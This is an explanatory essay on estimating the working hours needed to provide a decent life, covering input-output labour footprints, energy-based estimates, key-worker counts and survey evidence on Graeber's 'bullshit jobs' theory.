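One way to set the ceiling is to work out how much money would bring everyone up to the minimum. Suppose five people have incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £60,000 and £100,000, and the minimum is £20,000. The first person is £10,000 short. Capping the richest person's income at £90,000 would raise exactly that amount, so the ceiling is £90,000. Gough cites a 2017 estimate, based on the same principle, that puts the ceiling for Britain at about £150,000 a year per person. The method assumes that people would earn as much as they do now even if the state took everything above the ceiling. That is doubtful, and Gough offers no answer to the problem of incentives. Researchers have also asked groups of Londoners what counts as living in luxury, and the answers included a second home, a housekeeper and five or more holidays a year.

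Gough's own ceiling comes mainly from the climate, and it conflicts with the British floor. He cites an estimate that emissions have to fall to 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per person by 2030 and 0.7 tonnes by 2050 for a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. A 2010 study found that if everyone in Britain lived on the Minimum Income Standard, emissions would still be 7.3 tonnes each, nearly three times the 2030 ceiling. Cleaner electricity has probably lowered that figure since. Gough therefore thinks the public's list of necessities must change, and that citizens' assemblies should revise it knowing the emissions behind each item. The worldwide list fits much more easily. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues calculated that ten billion people could have decent living standards in 2050 with over 60 per cent less energy than the world uses now, if they had advanced technology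 and the rich consumed far less.

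## How many hours it would take to provide enough

In principle, one can count the hours of work it takes to supply a given standard of living. Several writers tried this, or something like it, before Keynes made his forecast.

### Early estimates

Paul Lafargue, a French socialist and Marx's son-in-law, called for a law against working more than three hours a day in *The Right to Be Lazy* (1883). His main evidence was the speed of machines. A good knitter made five stitches a minute by hand, while a circular knitting machine made 30,000, so the machine did a hundred hours of her work in a minute. But Lafargue never added up the hours needed to produce food, housing and everything else, so his three-hour limit was more a demand than an estimate.

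The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin roughly estimated the hours needed in *The Conquest of Bread* (1892). He imagined the people of Paris and its surroundings supplying themselves, with most adults working five hours a day from their early twenties until 45 or 50. He reckoned that about 150 five-hour days a year would cover food, housing and clothing, leaving about as many again for wine, furniture, transport and so on. He also reached the five-hour day by a cruder argument, which depends entirely on his guess about how much labour was wasted. He thought so many people did useless or harmful work, or none, that the number of real producers could double, and if twenty people share the work of ten, a ten-hour day falls to five.

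In 1912 the Austrian engineer Josef Popper-Lynkeus proposed a compulsory labour service that would supply everyone with the necessities of life. From a list of necessities and the labour they required, he concluded that twelve years of service at 35 hours a week would be enough. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2025) spreads those twelve years over a forty-year working life with 5.6 weeks of holiday a year, which gives a week of about 12 hours. The same conversion gives roughly 19 to 24 hours a week for Kropotkin's plan. Both men based their plans on the needs of their own time, and Popper-Lynkeus's service didn't have to provide modern health care, computers or household appliances.

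### Counting indirect labour

The hard part of any such estimate is counting the labour that goes into a product indirectly. A loaf of bread takes the baker's time, but also some of the time of the people who built the oven and the people who made its steel. Input-output accounting, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, is a way to count all this labour without counting any of it twice.

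Suppose an economy makes only machines and food. Making a machine takes 2 hours of work and wears out 0.2 of another machine. Making a unit of food takes 1 hour and wears out 0.1 of a machine. Then

labour in a machine = 2 + 0.2 × labour in a machine

which gives 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5 hours. A unit of food takes 1 + 0.1 × 2.5, or 1.25 hours. Tracing the labour backwards gives the same result for the machine: 2 hours to make it, 0.4 for the machinery used up in making it, 0.08 for the machinery used up in making that, and so on, with each step a fifth of the one before.

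A household that eats 12 units of food a week therefore needs 15 hours of work, 12 on a farm and 3 making machines. If the country imports its machines, foreigners do those 3 hours, and the country's statistics on working time include only the other 12.

Real economies need one such equation for every product. In matrix form they are

λ = l + λA, so λ = l(I − A)⁻¹

where l lists the direct hours in each product, A lists how much of every other product each one uses up, I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1) and λ lists the total hours. Multiplying each total by the quantity people consume, and adding the results, gives their labour footprint, all the paid hours at home and abroad that go into what they consume. In practice the tables record money instead of physical units, so λ is measured in hours per euro of spending. This causes some trouble later.

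### Two baskets for Britain

McElroy and O'Neill used this method to estimate how many hours of work a decent life would require, which they believe nobody had done comprehensively before. They used 2019 data, from the last year before the pandemic, in EXIOBASE 3, a set of tables that links 200 product sectors in each region of the world economy. They calculated what a given standard of living would cost each type of British household, multiplied each cost by the number of such households, and sorted the total into thirteen categories such as clothing and transport. Then they scaled Britain's actual spending in each category up or down to match and calculated the hours of work needed to supply it.

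They did this for two standards. "Decent living" is Rao and Min's worldwide list of material requirements. "Good life" is the Minimum Income Standard for 2019, which members of the British public had agreed on, plus things households mostly don't buy for themselves, such as schools, hospitals and government.

They convert the total hours into a working week by dividing them by 46.6 weeks, which allows for the legal minimum holiday, and by 80 per cent of the population aged 15 to 64, which amounts to forty working years out of a possible fifty. If only 70 per cent worked, each of them would have to work a seventh more, and a 46-hour week would become a 52-hour one. *The international division of labor* points out that each society sets its own expectations about who does paid work, through its retirement age, schooling and attitude to women's employment.

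| | Spending in 2019 | Hours a week for each person in work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living | €624 billion | 17.5 | about 820 |
| Good life | €1,595 billion | 45.5 | about 2,120 |
| Actual British consumption | €2,561 billion | 64.7 | about 3,020 |

McElroy and O'Neill round these weeks to 18, 46 and 65 hours. The 18-hour week comes to almost the same number of hours a year as Keynes's fifteen-hour week. The 46-hour week, which would provide what the British public considers the minimum using 2019 methods, is close to the average British worker's annual hours in 1951, by Crafts's figures.

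Providing the good life takes 19 fewer hours of work a week than producing what Britain actually consumes. Recreation accounts for 8.6 hours of the difference and transport for 3.9.

The 46-hour figure depends on several judgements. McElroy and O'Neill cut health spending by 30 per cent, because studies have repeatedly found that 20 to 40 per cent of it is wasted. They took out defence, which was about 28 per cent of spending on public administration and defence, and left education and university research at their present level. They also kept only a fifth of the childcare in the public's budgets, which assume that all parents work full-time, because only about a fifth of British children have parents who all do. But if 80 per cent of working-age people worked 46 hours a week, as the estimate implies, many more children would need paid care, unless parents took their ten years out of work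 while the children were small.

### What the smaller basket leaves out

The 18-hour estimate, the figure most favourable to the claim that productivity has made most work unnecessary, relies on a list by Rao and Min that was never meant as a budget for a whole country. McElroy and O'Neill set spending to zero on nearly everything the list does not mention. Their decent-living Britain has no mattresses, chairs or cutlery, no insurance, no police or fire service and no parliament. Every household, however large, lives in a one-bedroom flat, and health spending is 13 per cent of its actual level. Rao and Min presumably did not intend people to go without mattresses, so part of this comes from reading literally a list written for another purpose.

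The most important omission, though less visible than the furniture, is investment. Real input-output tables usually record purchases of machines and buildings separately, as investment, and the decent-living scenario sets investment to zero. In the small case above, this would be like leaving out the quarter of an hour for wear on machines and counting each unit of food at 1 hour instead of 1.25. Britain could live that way for a few years on its existing roads, hospitals and power stations, but they would gradually fall apart.

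The scenario is also inconsistent about skills. About a third of its hours are highly skilled work, yet nobody in it has more than nine years of schooling.

Recreation, paid care and the upkeep of buildings and machines account for 18.5 of the 28 hours between the two baskets. Most of the rest is government, health care and education. McElroy and O'Neill also calculate a middle case, which adds government, public safety, universities, childcare, insurance and the upkeep of capital to the smaller basket and takes 36.7 hours a week. That seems a better estimate than 18 hours of the least a society like Britain could manage on with its present methods, though it still includes only 13 per cent of what Britain spends on health care.

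### Hours worked abroad

The labour footprint of a British resident, meaning the work behind what they consume, is 65 hours a week. People in other countries do 54 per cent of that work, or about 35 hours. This is more than the whole footprint of an Indian resident, which is 31.7 hours in the same unit, of which only 3 per cent is imported. The hours that people work at home to supply their own country's consumption vary much less, from 30 in Britain to 39 in China. Most of the difference between rich and poor countries in the labour behind their consumption comes from imports.

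McElroy and O'Neill conclude that Britain's free time owes more to its ability to draw on other countries' labour than to Keynes's forecast coming true. The 2019 figures do show that the British working week is a poor measure of the labour needed to support a British standard of living. Testing whether imports also explain why the week got shorter would require labour footprints for earlier decades.

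Imported goods are also often made with less machinery. Suppose a shirt takes three hours to make in a workshop abroad and would take one hour in an automated British factory. Making it in Britain would add one hour to British work and cut the shirt's labour footprint from three hours to one. Britain could therefore probably supply itself with fewer than 35 extra hours a week, though the shirt would cost more, which is why Britain imports it. The count is right about the work that people abroad now do for British consumers, but it is a much weaker guide to how much work the same goods require.

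The world as a whole cannot import goods, so its average footprint of 37.7 hours equals the paid work people do. If everyone lived on the smaller basket, supplied as Britain's is, the world would need less than half of that work. The middle case would need almost exactly what the world does now. For everyone to have what the British public considers the minimum, the average working week would have to rise by about eight hours. Whether the world already works more than it needs to therefore depends on the basket chosen, and the gap between the baskets is larger than any likely error in the method.

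### How much the estimates can bear

The data are from 2019, so they don't reflect any effect AI has had on productivity since then. For the good life to take 15 hours, output per hour would have to triple throughout the supply chain. At 2 per cent growth a year that would take 56 years, if the public's idea of the minimum stayed the same, which it hasn't so far. It might take longer, because services account for 60 to 65 per cent of the hours in the good life and are the kind of work most exposed to cost disease. Some plans cover a period this long. The Global Justice Project's *Defining the Target* proposes that average incomes in every country converge on €60,000 a year by 2100, and still includes a substantial cut in working hours.

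Estimating labour from spending can make the hours needed look too low. If a budget allows £20 for a coat where people now spend £60, the method counts a third of the labour. That is right if people buy a third as many coats, but it may be badly wrong if they buy the same number of cheaper ones, since a cheap coat can take as long to sew as an expensive one. Minimum budgets are full of cheap versions of ordinary things, so the hours for the good life could well be too low. Similarly, a lower rent doesn't mean that fewer people built the flat. The spending categories also differ between the two sets of figures. Groceries cost €132 billion in the good life against €96 billion in reality, although nobody eats more, because some food counts as recreation in the figures for actual spending.

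Other assumptions raise the estimate. The model assumes that Britain keeps supplying things the way it does now, so the hours for the good life include making and servicing the cars in the budgets of families with children. Better buses might provide the same journeys with less work, but the model can't be used to estimate that saving because it is based on the existing economy. The estimate also includes pointless jobs, because the model cuts a whole sector's hours in proportion to spending. If a tenth of the people in banking do nothing useful, a tenth of the banking hours in the total are unnecessary.

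The estimates leave out unpaid work. Part of the 28-hour difference between the two baskets is childcare, which is paid work in the good-life basket and unpaid work by parents in the smaller one. McElroy and O'Neill think that counting unpaid work might bring the two closer together. It would also raise both totals considerably. In 1970, American men and women averaged over 25 hours of unpaid work a week, more than the entire paid week in the decent-living scenario.

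### Energy and materials instead of hours

Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan are much more optimistic, but their result is not about working time. *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all* (2024) combines other researchers' estimates of the energy and materials that decent living standards require. Its basket updates Rao and Min's list and includes 60 square metres of living space for a family of four, a laptop for each household and a phone for everyone over ten.

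The energy estimate is 14.7 gigajoules per person a year if the whole world used the most efficient technology now available, and 21.5 with technology already in wide use. For the 8.5 billion people expected in 2050, that is 125 to 183 exajoules (billions of gigajoules) a year, or 30 to 44 per cent of what the world used in 2019. Materials come to between 29 and 42 per cent of present use. The "30 per cent" in the paper's summary is therefore the low end of both ranges. The low figure for materials is based on vegetarian diets, more flats, more building in wood and moving over half of car travel to public transport.

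Hickel and Sullivan use energy and materials as a stand-in for productive capacity, and conclude that the world could meet everyone's basic needs with about 30 per cent of its existing capacity. They don't estimate working hours, so their result doesn't establish that 30 per cent of the world's 37.7-hour week, about 11 hours, would be enough.

Energy use can be a fair guide to labour in some comparisons, but not between countries. In McElroy and O'Neill's model, the smaller basket uses 30 per cent of Britain's energy and 27 per cent of its labour, and the good life uses 62 per cent of the energy and 70 per cent of the labour. Americans, however, consume about as much labour as the British do and more than twice as much energy. Energy would probably also be a poor guide to labour when technology becomes more efficient, because insulating a house saves gas every winter but takes builders' time,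 and a nurse's hour uses hardly any energy whichever technology the hospital has.

The two studies' energy estimates can be compared directly, and they differ. McElroy and O'Neill put the smaller basket at 35 gigajoules per person, about 1.6 times the higher of Hickel and Sullivan's figures and 2.4 times the lower. Hickel and Sullivan's sources add up the physical requirements of each item, assuming good equipment, while McElroy and O'Neill start from the British economy as it is. McElroy and O'Neill suspect that the item-by-item approach misses things like infrastructure, investment and government, and concede that their own cannot represent a thoroughly reorganised economy. The choice of method would presumably affect estimates of hours too. An item-by-item count for the same basket, assuming the best available methods, could come out well below 18 hours, but nobody seems to have published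 one.

The requirement also depends on distribution. By Hickel and Sullivan's figures, allowing as much inequality as people tend to consider fair adds 40 per cent to it. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed* finds that the world uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials needed for decent living for all, but only about 1.5 times what would be needed if each country's present inequality continued. If the same holds for labour, much of the apparent slack in the world's working time would disappear unless countries became more equal.

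### Essential workers

The pandemic provided a rough check of a different kind, because governments had to decide quickly which jobs could not stop. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, counted the people in such jobs, whom it calls key workers, in its *World Employment and Social Outlook 2023*. Its eight groups of key workers include those in food production, health, retail and security. According to a summary by IOE, an international employers' organisation, key workers make up 52 per cent of the workforce across 90 countries but only 34 per cent in high-income ones.

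Assuming key workers put in average hours, sharing their work equally among everyone would cut the world's 37.7-hour week to about 20 hours, close to the 18 hours of the decent-living scenario. The agreement is partly coincidental, because the two estimates have different errors.

A lockdown list covers what a society cannot do without for some months. Schools can close and bridge repairs can wait that long, so the ILO's groups leave out teachers as such, although no country could manage without them for a generation. The list thus omits much of what separates the 18 hours from the 37. But it also includes whole occupations, so it counts the lorry driver who delivers garden furniture and the shop assistant who sells perfume. Janine Berg, an economist at the ILO, told VOA that the definition covers the entire agricultural food chain. That helps to explain the high share in poor countries,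 where many people farm with little machinery. With better equipment, far fewer farmers could feed the same population.

The 34 per cent for rich countries is even less useful as a measure of necessary labour. It would suggest that about 10 of the 30 hours a week that Britons work for their own country's consumption are essential. But a British list of key workers doesn't include the farm and factory workers abroad who supply British shops, and Britain could not have got through a lockdown without them.

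## How many workers say their own job is useless

McElroy and O'Neill's estimates of necessary labour include whatever pointless jobs the economy already has. If there are many such jobs, people could work less without giving up anything they consume. One way to find them is to ask workers about their own jobs. In surveys, between about 5 and 40 per cent say that their job is useless or close to it, depending mostly on how the question is worded.

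### Graeber's theory

In *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*, a short essay for a radical magazine, Graeber (2013) argued that Keynes had been right about technology and that rich countries could already manage on fifteen hours of work a week. He wrote that few of the jobs created since the 1920s had much to do with making or delivering consumer goods. Farm, factory and domestic work had shrunk, while professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service jobs had grown from a quarter of American employment in 1910 to three-quarters in 2000. He singled out financial services, corporate law, public relations and administration, and suspected that many people in these fields secretly thought their work was unnecessary.

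Graeber later said the essay began as a hunch. The magazine's page received more than a million hits, and office workers wrote to him to confess that their own jobs were pointless. In *Bullshit Jobs*, Graeber (2018) developed the idea into a theory, defining a bullshit job as paid work so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it can't justify it, though they feel they have to pretend otherwise. He thought these jobs often pay well. A cleaner's job may be unpleasant and badly paid, but it doesn't qualify, because people need clean buildings.

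He sorted them into five types. "Flunkies" make someone else look important, like a receptionist in an office with hardly any visitors. "Goons", such as lobbyists and telemarketers, act aggressively for an employer, often because rival firms have goons too. "Duct tapers" patch up problems that the organisation could have fixed for good, for instance by copying data between two unlinked computer systems. "Box tickers" produce the reports and forms that let an organisation claim to be doing something it isn't. "Taskmasters" supervise people who need no supervision or invent pointless work for them.

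Graeber anticipated the objection that a profit-seeking firm shouldn't pay people it doesn't need, and answered it with a theory of "managerial feudalism". *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2021) summarises the theory before testing it. In this account, since the 1970s the rich have made their money less by producing things than by taking a share of what others produce, mainly through finance. Feudal lords also lived off what others produced, and spent part of their income on retinues. Modern executives similarly gain status from the number of people under them, and those people want assistants of their own. Automation frees workers to fill these posts, and student debt pushes young graduates to accept them.

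Graeber also thought the system survived because it suited those in power, who had reason to fear a population with free time. When critics called this a conspiracy theory, he replied that nobody has to plan such an outcome. Soviet leaders demanded full employment without checking what the jobs were for, and officials invented useless jobs without being ordered to.

Part of the theory doesn't depend on feudalism. One early reader of the essay objected that private firms hire people because the workers make them money, and another answered that a law firm can be profitable for its owners while draining the rest of the economy. A lobbyist who wins a subsidy at everyone else's expense may earn an employer far more than the lobbyist's salary, so the job makes sense to the firm even though it could be useless or harmful to society.

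Graeber never measured how many useless jobs there are. He took 37 per cent from a British poll in which workers judged their own jobs, then assumed without evidence that 37 per cent of the remaining jobs existed only to support the useless ones, as when a cleaner works in a useless firm's offices. He put the total at slightly over 50 per cent, though his own figures give 60 (37 plus 37 per cent of 63). Soffia and colleagues object that he had made workers the best judges of their jobs, so cleaners who find their jobs useless are already in the first 37 per cent, and nobody else can add those who don't. Graeber has a point about working time, because if the firm closed, nobody would need to clean its offices, whatever the cleaner thought of the job.

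### What the surveys asked

YouGov designed its British poll, *More than a third of British workers…* (2015), to test the essay. It asked workers whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. Half said it was, 37 per cent said it was not and 13 per cent were unsure. The Dutch firm Schouten & Nelissen found that 40 per cent of Dutch workers did not experience their job as meaningful, but Soffia and colleagues could find very little information about the firm's method.

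Academic researchers have used larger surveys with milder questions. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2018) counts workers who disagreed with the statement "My job is useful to society". In 2015, 8 per cent of more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries disagreed, and another 17 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. The paper's full sample of 100,000 workers in 47 countries covers four rounds of the survey since 1989. Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, whose interviewers visit people at home and ask how often they have "the feeling of doing useful work". They counted a job as useless if the worker answered "rarely" or "never". In 2015, 4.8 per cent of employees in the European Union gave one of those answers.

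Walo (2023), in *'Bullshit' After All?*, counted 19 per cent of workers in an American survey as seeing their jobs as socially useless. The survey asked how often people felt they made a positive impact on their community and society. In the newest detailed figure, from Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, Zhou, Davies and colleagues found that 5 per cent of workers rarely or never felt they were doing useful work (*What Makes Work Meaningful?*).

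| Survey | Workers | Question | Answer taken as "useless" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | British adults in work | Is your job making a meaningful contribution to the world? | It is not | 37% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2024 | 5,889 | The same | It is not | 33% |
| YouGov, United States, 2025 | 613 | The same | It is not | 20% |
| Walo, United States, 2015 | 1,811 | How often do you feel you have a positive impact on society, or do useful work? | Rarely or never | 19% |
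| Dur and van Lent, 37 countries, 2015 | Over 27,000 | "My job is useful to society" | Disagree | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues, European Union, 2015 | 29,784 | How often do you feel you do useful work? | Rarely or never | 4.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, United Kingdom, 2023–24 | 5,465 | The same | Rarely or never | 5% |

Differences between countries can't explain the spread, because the estimates vary almost as much within Britain alone. In 2015, 37 per cent of British workers answered no to YouGov's question, 10 per cent disagreed that their job was useful to society, and 5.6 per cent of employees in Britain and Ireland rarely or never felt that they did useful work. By 2024, the figure was 33 per cent for YouGov's question and still 5 per cent for the question about useful work.

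A question about contributing to "the world" is hard to say yes to. A hairdresser may be sure that customers leave happy and still hesitate to claim that much. A question about "useful work" is easier to say yes to, because a worker may take it to mean useful to the employer. *Social stratification in meaningful work* separates usefulness to the production process from wider social significance, and someone who writes very effective junk mail could score high on the first and low on the second. Soffia and colleagues defend their question by arguing that Graeber required only that a job supply something people want. But respondents were not using Graeber's definition, and some were probably thinking of their employer.

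Wording also affects answers within a single group. In YouGov's *Meaningful Jobs* (2025), 20 per cent of 613 American workers said their job was not making a meaningful contribution to the world. When the same workers were asked how much of their job they considered meaningful, only 3 per cent said none of it.

The way researchers reached people may also affect the figures. YouGov's American respondents had volunteered for an online panel, while the European survey sends interviewers to people's homes. Under Graeber's definition, people in bullshit jobs feel obliged to pretend their jobs are useful, so a defender could argue that they would also pretend to an interviewer. That may hide some useless jobs, but the 3 per cent came from an online poll, so low figures also occur without interviewers.

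None of these surveys asked workers whether it would matter if their job disappeared, which is the question that best fits Graeber's definition. He told Benedict Clouette in an interview that people in pointless jobs are fairly confident that the job's disappearance would make no difference, or would even improve the world slightly. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work? (2026)* came closest by asking workers to rate single tasks against five statements adapted from Graeber, including "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". Asking about tasks could also reveal pointless hours inside useful jobs, which a question about the whole job tends to miss.

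### Whether the share is growing

Surveys do not support Graeber's claim that the share of jobs people consider bullshit was rising rapidly. In the European data the share fell from 7.2 per cent in 2005 to 5.5 in 2010 and 4.8 in 2015. (Soffia and colleagues give 7.8 for 2005 in their text, but their own counts, 1,541 of 21,536 employees, come to 7.2.) Dur and van Lent found 6 per cent in 1989, 10 in 1997, 6 in 2005 and 8 in 2015, with higher shares in recessions. In YouGov's polls, the British share fell by four points in nine years, and the American share was 24 per cent in the earlier poll and 20 in 2025. Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the European survey, reports in its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026) that more than 80 per cent of workers find their work useful.

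These surveys go back only to 1989, and Graeber dated managerial feudalism from the 1970s, so the share of workers who call their jobs useless may have risen before the surveys began. Dur and van Lent did find that, at any given age, people born before the Second World War were less likely than later generations to call their jobs useless. Many people share Graeber's impression of decline. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 53 per cent of Americans thought that all or most jobs had made a meaningful contribution fifty years earlier, while 43 per cent said so of jobs now. But many of them were not yet born in the 1970s, and the memories of the rest are weak evidence about jobs then.

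### Who says it

European workers' answers for 2015 show nearly the opposite of the pattern Graeber expected, in which useless jobs cluster in finance, law, marketing, management and administration.

| Occupation | Graeber's view | Rarely or never feel they do useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | Useful | 1.0% |
| Legal, social and cultural professionals | Mixed, with corporate law useless | 1.3% |
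| Teachers | Useful | 1.7% |
| Business and administration professionals | Mostly useless | 1.9% |
| General office clerks | Mostly useless | 2.8% |
| Sales workers, many of them in shops | Mostly useful | 7.7% |
| Cleaners and helpers | Useful | 8.1% |
| Refuse workers and similar | Useful | 9.7% |
| Labourers in mining, building, factories and transport | Useful | 15.2% |

Graeber was right about teachers and nurses. But refuse collectors and others whose absence a city would notice within a week are among the most likely to doubt that their work is useful, while the office workers he thought were secretly miserable seldom do. The evidence is also against his idea that student debt traps graduates in useless jobs. Among British workers under 30, 7.2 per cent of graduates rarely or never felt useful, compared with 14.6 per cent of non-graduates. In YouGov's American poll, 53 per cent of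 people whose jobs involve no emails or meetings called their work a meaningful contribution, compared with 64 per cent of people who spend at least half the job on them.

Other data support him more on finance and marketing. Dur and van Lent found that more than 14 per cent of finance managers, sales agents and brokers, and people in marketing and public relations called their jobs socially useless. Economists were also among the twenty occupations with the highest shares, as were assemblers and machine operators, at close to 14 per cent. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 53 per cent of British workers in finance, and the same share in retail, said their job made no meaningful contribution, compared with 13 per cent in health. Dur and van Lent also found that 11 per cent of workers in business called their jobs useless, compared with 3 per cent in the public sector.

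Walo's study gives Graeber's theory its strongest support. In the raw American answers, transport workers were the most likely to call their jobs useless, at 31.7 per cent, and education workers the least likely, at 4.6 per cent, according to Dolan (2023), in *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory*. Walo then compared people with equally routine work, equal freedom to decide how to do it and equally good managers. In that comparison, people in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to feel their jobs were useless, managers 1.9 times as likely and office assistants 1.6 times, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. Of the occupations Graeber had named, only law did not fit this pattern.

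Adjusting for working conditions can reverse which occupation has the larger share of workers who feel their jobs are useless. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 per cent of drivers and 45 per cent of clerks feel this way in dull, badly run workplaces, compared with 5 and 10 per cent in good ones. The share is higher among clerks in both kinds of workplace. But if 80 per cent of drivers and only 10 per cent of clerks work in the bad ones, the overall shares are 25 per cent of drivers and 13.5 per cent of clerks.

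Walo's result and the European ranking don't necessarily conflict. The raw shares count everyone who feels their job is useless, and most of these people work outside the occupations Graeber criticised most. The adjusted figures suggest that something about office, sales and finance jobs makes people doubt them even when conditions are decent. Walo told Dolan that this supports the claim that some kinds of work really are useless, but accepted that his article can't prove it.

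### Alienation and bad management

Soffia and colleagues think most people who call their work useless are doing useful work under bad conditions. They draw on Marx, who thought wage labour estranged people from their work by stopping them from developing their abilities in it. On this view, a cleaner may feel useless because her supervisor ignores her, even though the offices would soon be filthy without her.

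Among nearly 60 other features of people's jobs, having a boss who respects you was most strongly linked to saying the work was useful, followed by being able to use your own ideas and having enough time to do the job. The British data for 2023–24 show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that 44 per cent of workers with strong support from managers always felt they did useful work, compared with 19 per cent of those with little support. Pay made little difference, and the best-paid third were slightly less likely to feel useful than the worst-paid third.

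The links are moderate. The correlation with a respectful boss is 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the answers, measured by rank. The same person rates both the boss and the job, so a bad week could lower both ratings, and managers may also neglect people whose jobs they know are pointless. Dur and van Lent compared the quality of factory management in 14 countries with the share of useless jobs and found no effect of management, but national averages for factories are a crude test, as Soffia and colleagues say.

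Dur and van Lent examined four other possible causes. They found no link with laws that make it hard to dismiss people. They found some support for the other three, which were firms keeping idle staff through a recession, harm done by the industry itself, and the division of labour, which can leave someone who assembles washing machines unable to see what a part is for. A country could reduce working time by dropping idle or harmful jobs and lose nothing, but dropping the assembler's job would leave it with fewer washing machines.

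Whatever the cause, feeling that one's job is useless goes with unhappiness, as Graeber said. British workers who felt this way scored 49.3 out of 100 on a wellbeing scale, compared with 64.5 for other workers. Soffia and colleagues accept this part of his theory, but caution that depression may also lead people to underrate their work.

### From jobs to hours

Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week and 5 of their jobs are useless. Without those jobs, 3,800 hours of work remain, or 38 hours a week each if all 100 people share them. The last column of the table shows how many years of ordinary productivity growth, at 2 per cent a year, would allow the same cut in hours with output unchanged.

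| Share of jobs that are useless | Where the share comes from | Hours saved | New week | Years of growth with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Soffia and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | 2 | 38 | 2.6 |
| 8% | Dur and van Lent | 3.2 | 36.8 | 4.2 |
| 19% | Walo | 7.6 | 32.4 | 10.6 |
| 37% | YouGov, 2015 | 14.8 | 25.2 | 23 |
| 50% | Graeber's lower estimate of all useless work | 20 | 20 | 35 |

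Getting to fifteen hours this way would require 62.5 per cent of jobs to be useless, slightly more than Graeber's highest estimate. Campaigners for shorter hours have used the large figures. Big Issue's *Millions of Brits think their jobs are 'meaningless'* converts YouGov's 33 per cent to 11 million British workers and links this to calls for a four-day week. The Skills and Employment Survey's 5 per cent would be about 1.7 million people. A four-day week with no loss of output would require a fifth of all work to be useless, which is about the share Walo reports and four times the European share.

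All these savings assume that the people released can take over part of everyone else's work. A public relations consultant can't replace a nurse next month, so closing useless jobs would first cause unemployment, and working weeks would get shorter only after retraining. The saving also depends on how many hours people in useless jobs work. In Europe, young people and workers in elementary jobs are the most likely to doubt that their work is useful, and many of them probably work part-time. If the useless 5 per cent averaged 30 hours a week while the whole workforce averaged 40, the saving would be 1.5 hours instead of 2. Counting support work would make the saving larger. If every four useless jobs also kept one cleaner or technician busy, the 5 per cent would become 6.25 and the saving 2.5 hours.

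Useless hours inside useful jobs could add much more. Graeber cited an American office survey in which emails, administration, interruptions and wasteful meetings took up 46 per cent of working time, and classed all of it as bullshit. Soffia and colleagues object that answering an email is often part of the job. The American answers on how much of a job is meaningful look like a better source. In those, 27 per cent of workers said "some of it" and 15 per cent "about half". If "most" means three-quarters of the job and "some" means a quarter, about 40 per cent of working time is not meaningful, or 16 hours of a 40-hour week. But this doesn't show how much work could stop, because people can find necessary work meaningless. A cleaner may find no meaning in mopping a hospital ward, for example, but the hospital still needs it done.

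Many more workers want to work less than feel their job is useless. In Eurofound's 2024 European survey, a third of workers said they would like shorter hours, up from 27 per cent in 2015.

### How workers can misjudge their jobs

Graeber conceded that there is no objective measure of social value, but argued that workers know their own jobs better than anyone else does. They do know best what they do all day, but whether the work is useful often depends on what happens elsewhere.

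Some people underrate their work because they see little of the good it does. A washing machine assembler never meets the families who use the machines, and a refuse worker meets residents mainly when they complain. People may also answer about their own post when the question is about the work. A bus driver in a large depot can reasonably think nobody would notice if he left, since a colleague would cover the route. But Graeber's test in the essay was what would happen if a whole occupation vanished, and by that test bus drivers are clearly useful.

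Other workers overrate the usefulness of their jobs. In The Economist's interview *Bullshit jobs and the yoke of managerial feudalism*, Graeber gave the examples of people who write reports that nobody reads and people who unknowingly work for a scam. They would sincerely say that their job was useful, so every survey would miss them. Pride could also lead people to overrate their jobs. Among Americans, 62 per cent say that their own job makes a meaningful contribution, but only 43 per cent say that all or most jobs do. They may be flattering themselves, or they may know too little about what other people do.

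When employers are in conflict, workers can misjudge how useful their jobs are, and examining the job more closely can't correct the error. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a commercial dispute may each be indispensable to a client, and each would be right to say so, but the result might have been the same if both clients had hired half as many lawyers. Asking either lawyer can't reveal this, which is one reason economists have looked for measures of wasted work that don't rely on workers' opinions.

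## How economists measure wasted work

The main argument against widespread useless work is that an employer who wants a profit won't pay people for nothing, which Graeber tried to answer with his idea of managerial feudalism. The free-market institute IREF goes further and judges whether a job is useful by whether other people are willing to pay for it. If a shoe company employs marketing staff who add nothing, a rival without them can sell equally good shoes for less, and customers will switch. The Economist's 2018 column *Are you stuck in a “bullshit job”?* adds that executives hold share options tied to profit targets and can be ousted by activist investors, so they are unlikely to keep many idle staff.

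Useful jobs, like the washing machine assembler's, can also look pointless to the people doing them. Ryan Avent made this argument in The Economist soon after Graeber's essay appeared. Appel (2013), in *A Career In Busywork*, quotes his comparison of office administrators with workers on a production line. Avent thought dull jobs were nothing new, but it bothered him that so little of the recent growth had gone into higher pay and more free time.

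Google tested whether it needed its managers. According to Third Bit's *Bullshit Jobs and Parkinson's Law* (2026), the engineers who ran the study expected management to be just overhead, but the teams with the best managers did significantly better. When the company tried removing layers of management, engineers asked for their managers back because they needed someone to deal with other teams and help them think about their careers. This is good evidence that coordination can be worth paying for, though it comes from one firm and doesn't show how many managers a firm needs.

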